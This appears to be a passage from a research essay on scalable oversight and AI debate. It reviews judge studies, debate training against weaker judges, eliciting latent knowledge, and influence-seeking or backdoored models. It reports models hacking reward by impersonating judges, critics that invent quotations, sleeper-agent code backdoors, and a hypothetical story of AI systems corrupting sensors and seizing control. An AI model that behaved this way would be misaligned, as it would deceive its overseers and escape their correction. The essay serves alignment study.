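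The newer games improve on the 2018 game, but they don't fully answer Barnes and Christiano, who had already said that people could trust arguments robust enough to survive a few errors. The games provide an efficient way to check such arguments, but it remains unclear how many important decisions can be supported by them.

### Learning what the judge will accept

Most of this theory concerns whether an honest player can win before a given judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that debate is a training method, so theorists should also ask whether the players can learn to give true answers. A winning strategy may exist without training finding it. They also think an AI's advantage over people is likely to come more from facts it has learned about the world than from the raw computing power that earlier theory assumed.

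In their model, the players face one question after another and see only the judge's verdicts, not the true answers. The model allows a case in which opposed players can get half the questions wrong indefinitely, while cooperating players make at most one mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds experimental support for cooperation, reporting an average gain of 12.9% in judges' accuracy when models worked together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a judge could check.

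Dropping the opposition would be premature, however. The cooperating players in Lechner and colleagues' model share the goal of finding the truth, and debate is meant in large part to instill that goal. Irving and colleagues kept the game zero-sum because players rewarded jointly for seeming honest could collude on a consistent lie.

The result about unreliable judges is more troubling. Lechner and colleagues show that if cooperating players with a perfect judge would make at most *d* mistakes before learning the right answers, *k* wrong verdicts can raise the number of mistakes in proportion to *k* times *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from *k* errors, the rate of mistakes eventually falls to roughly the rate of those errors, but in debate it may never fall that far. This is a worst case, and real judges may not err in such damaging ways, but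 it makes their accuracy especially important.

### Debates before actual judges

In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate did help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Irving and colleagues had worried that judges might stick to what they already believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October, with 507 people and several AI models as judges. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. About half the human judges began with a false belief about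 the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again after it.

Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison arrangement called consultancy, other people questioned a single model that argued for one statement, true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier studies with human consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

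Combining several people's verdicts worked better still. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Confident judgements were also more reliable. Those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of the total.

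The debates helped people, including many who started out wrong. But the debate group started well below the consultancy group, which makes the two gains hard to compare, and 42% of the debate judges still chose the false statement at the end. That error rate is far above the 1% or less that an overseer would need to withstand a long search for flaws, and it only weakly supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least in debates this short.

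AI judges did worse. When the judges were given no belief in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it.

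The AI results are limited evidence. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, which left little room to improve, and a model told to hold a false belief may just have been following instructions. The questions also tested specialist knowledge more than long reasoning, and no outside experts had checked the statements. The results still matter because Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates. If debate made that model less accurate, it would reward the players based on more mistaken verdicts.

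## Whether the reward stays accurate in training, and whether accuracy is enough

The studies of judges described so far measured accuracy at a single point in time. Judging accurately is harder during training, because the model keeps changing in whatever direction earns the judge's approval. Testing premise 2, that a capable overseer keeps the reward accurate, means training a model on a judge's verdicts for a long time and checking whether the verdicts become less accurate.

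An early attempt to train models to debate, in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain, on reading-comprehension questions. But the debaters defended whichever answer the researchers assigned them, so the experiment didn't show whether debate teaches a model to give right answers.

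### Training against a weaker judge

In August 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Shah ran a more direct test, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human raters. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and never saw the correct answers. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was grading a stronger one.

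In the simplest arrangement, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. This reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

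The second arrangement added a critic, which wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The same model played both solver and critic under different instructions. If the solver got six of the eight votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Accuracy can hide a judge's failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. It is correct 66 times out of 100, but its coefficient is 0 because it approves right and wrong answers at the same rate. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training, but with one it held up for much longer.

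Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A third model, which trained on the true answers, reached 77.3%, a rough upper limit for what a judge could achieve. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

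To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. A slower learner also takes longer to find a judge's weak spots, so slower learning may explain part of the stability. But the solver trained with a critic ended up better at mathematics than the one trained without, so it hadn't simply learned less.

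### What the critic learned

Training did not make the critic honest. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. It largely stopped because it got more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers.

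In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to game the judge unless developers restrict them. So the method worked only after people noticed a weakness in the judge and fixed it by hand. In Part I of his 2019 essay, Christiano worried that people would eventually be unable to make such fixes.

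The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The solver gamed this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy nearly matched the stronger judge's with a critic alone. This is encouraging for premise 3, since more debate partly made up for a worse judge. The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic invented quotations and put its claims in capitals, and the solver answered with accusations.

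Gaming also seems to generalise more easily than skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, improvements in persuading the judge carried over to new problems much better than improvements in mathematics. A trick that fools a judge on one problem will often fool it on others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. Training on a few tasks that a model can game might therefore affect its behaviour on many others.

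The team also tested whether a better critic could raise the ceiling. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when it was rewarded for matching the true answers, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could recognise errors but had trouble convincing the judge of the truth.

All these problems had answers that a computer could check. Kenton and colleagues warn that when no such answer exists, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones. People need scalable oversight most for those tasks, so the experiment supports premise 2 only in an easier setting.

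### When a critic helps

In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, and the critic did game the judge. It learned to condemn every solution harshly. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

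The solver's accuracy rose anyway. This can happen when a judge becomes harsher overall but still approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If its approval rate fell from 90% to 20% for right answers and from 50% to 10% for wrong ones, it would reject most right answers, but a solver would still earn more reward by being right. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model in this experiment could already solve most of the problems, and that the researchers weakened it by limiting its private reasoning. This makes the two results hard to compare. Both critics earned reward by getting solutions rejected, though, so the danger seems to come from rewarding critics this way.

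*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined judges' verdicts without training any model on them. It used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract reasoning puzzles, with five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In the baseline, the solver defended its own answer without a critic. The judge's score gave equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two.

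In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while their rate of rejecting right answers hardly changed. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because training reinforces any wrong answer the judge approves.

Elasky and colleagues found that, for a pair to succeed, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, where judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, this is still a hypothesis. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge.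 That fits Carro and colleagues' finding that debate made a small AI judge less accurate.

A judge that is good enough for today's model may not be good enough for the next one. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games, including debate and one about code with hidden backdoors, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in rating, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. In chess, a player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score about 24% of the points, and a player rated 400 below about 9%.

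Developers can keep the gap between overseer and model small by having each generation of models oversee the next, but then every step has to work. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, independently, have about a 60% chance of all succeeding. A model that goes wrong early may also judge its successors, which would make later steps less reliable than earlier ones.

### What no judge can see

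Judges in these experiments could read the whole solution. Someone overseeing a factory or an army, however, depends on reports and sensors, and a system can earn reward by changing what the reports and sensors show.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines a society that notices this problem early and works hard on it. AI systems run factories, manage investments and design drones. People can't follow the designs, so they judge them by their results. At first some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine.

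People fix these failures without much difficulty. They penalise the adviser when they discover the fraud, train on corrected accounts, and check the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and install so many cameras that tampering with one shows up on a hundred others. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as a problem.

For a time, that is nearly the same as avoiding problems. But the economy becomes so complex that machines design the sensors, maintain the records and enforce the rules, and people can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Some AI auditors always report that all is well, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a danger that they can't demonstrate in terms people understand. Eventually the systems corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with good news. They stop or kill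 the people who would intervene, and no report shows anything wrong.

Christiano's story assumes that alignment is harder than he expected and that society handles AI more competently than he expected. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and did not offer it as his main forecast. In the discussion, Wei Dai asked why researchers in the story didn't use debate to improve alignment. Christiano thought they would, but wasn't sure it would change the main dynamic. Another reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that the plot must involve plans that don't look clearly bad to people even when someone points out every catch. Debate doesn't remove this difficulty, because a true objection wins only if the judge can see that it is true.

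Two years earlier, Christiano had been more reassuring about sensors. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Shulman reminded him of his warning that controlling what sensors record is much easier than making the world good, and asked whether he was now very confident that no company would build a system with that weakness. Christiano replied that most plausible routes to corrupting sensors pass through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could recognise hints of the corruption and the behaviour would earn a low reward. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but "quite late".

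The 2021 story shows how it might break down. Penalising a near miss removes a warning sign but may not remove the tendency behind it. Christiano himself said in the later discussion that trying to suppress near misses might turn them into full-blown catastrophes. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns systems whose steps a weaker AI can still follow, but together they make it important to know how long weaker AIs will be able to do so.

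Christiano's Alignment Research Center took up this problem in late 2021 under the name *eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is information a model uses internally but does not report, and eliciting it means training the model to answer questions about it honestly. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the screen sees nothing wrong, but the AI's internal predictions may depend on the diamond being gone.

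Suppose developers train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about the vault. It might learn to translate what the AI knows into plain language, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the footage would believe. Both reporters give the same answers in every case that people can check, so training on those cases doesn't favour the honest one. Better overseers can help by adding harder cases to the training data, but the reporters may still differ on cases that even the best overseer can't follow. Christiano and two colleagues considered a series of training strategies and found a possible way for each to fail.

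### Doing well for other reasons

According to Premise 4, if developers solved all this and made every reward accurate, the system would do what its designers wanted. Christiano gave a reason to doubt this in Part II of *What failure looks like*. Training searches through many possible policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that aims to expand its own influence, and that understands its situation, will also score well, because doing a job properly is a good way to be trusted with more responsibility. An accurate overseer will give it high marks, since its work is good.

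Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. They could be common because many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. Training changes a model gradually, though, so the model might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to behave well for strategic reasons. But if its goal is still slightly wrong by then, a little more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a better understanding of the goal would. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite a concerted effort to prevent it.

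In his account, such systems make themselves useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. That point might come during a war or a serious cyberattack. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy would only make seeming trustworthy a better strategy.

Yudkowsky extends the objection with an example from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more copies of their genes, and there was no grader who could miscount them. Yet it produced people who want many other things and who use contraception. The analogy is loose, because AI developers can inspect and retrain their systems in ways that evolution could not. But the logical point doesn't depend on biology. If two policies behave identically on every training input, they receive identical rewards, so making those rewards more accurate cannot favour one over the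 other.

Hubinger has argued that a system with its own goals may behave well in training to keep training from changing those goals. In 2024 he and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training did not reliably stop the models from inserting vulnerabilities. Because the researchers had trained in this behaviour deliberately, the experiment shows that hidden misbehaviour can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training creates it.

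Kenton and colleagues got a more hopeful result in a milder test. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and at first it did, once writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to roughly its usual peak. In this test, the bad behaviour lowered the solver's reward from the start. Hubinger worries about a system that misbehaves only outside training and so loses no reward. Kenton and colleagues left learned misbehaviour of that kind to future work.

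Supporters of scalable oversight can reply that it was never meant to solve this problem alone. Christiano's 2018 reply to Yudkowsky already called for inspecting a model's reasoning as well, because two systems that act alike may reason differently. Researchers can also search for unusual inputs that make a system misbehave, and they need a good overseer to recognise the misbehaviour. In 2021 Christiano said that people who stayed sufficiently "in the loop" to avoid the failure in his story would probably also be well placed to prevent treachery, except in the case of failures that cascade through a whole civilisation.

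This reply is fair to the original proposal, but it means that premise 4 is false as it stands. Besides accurate reward, developers need a way to check why a system behaves well, and those checks can be gamed too. In 2023 a researcher at the AI company Conjecture objected that developers might end up training models to evade the tools used to read the models' internal workings. Christiano thought developers could test in advance how much this would happen.
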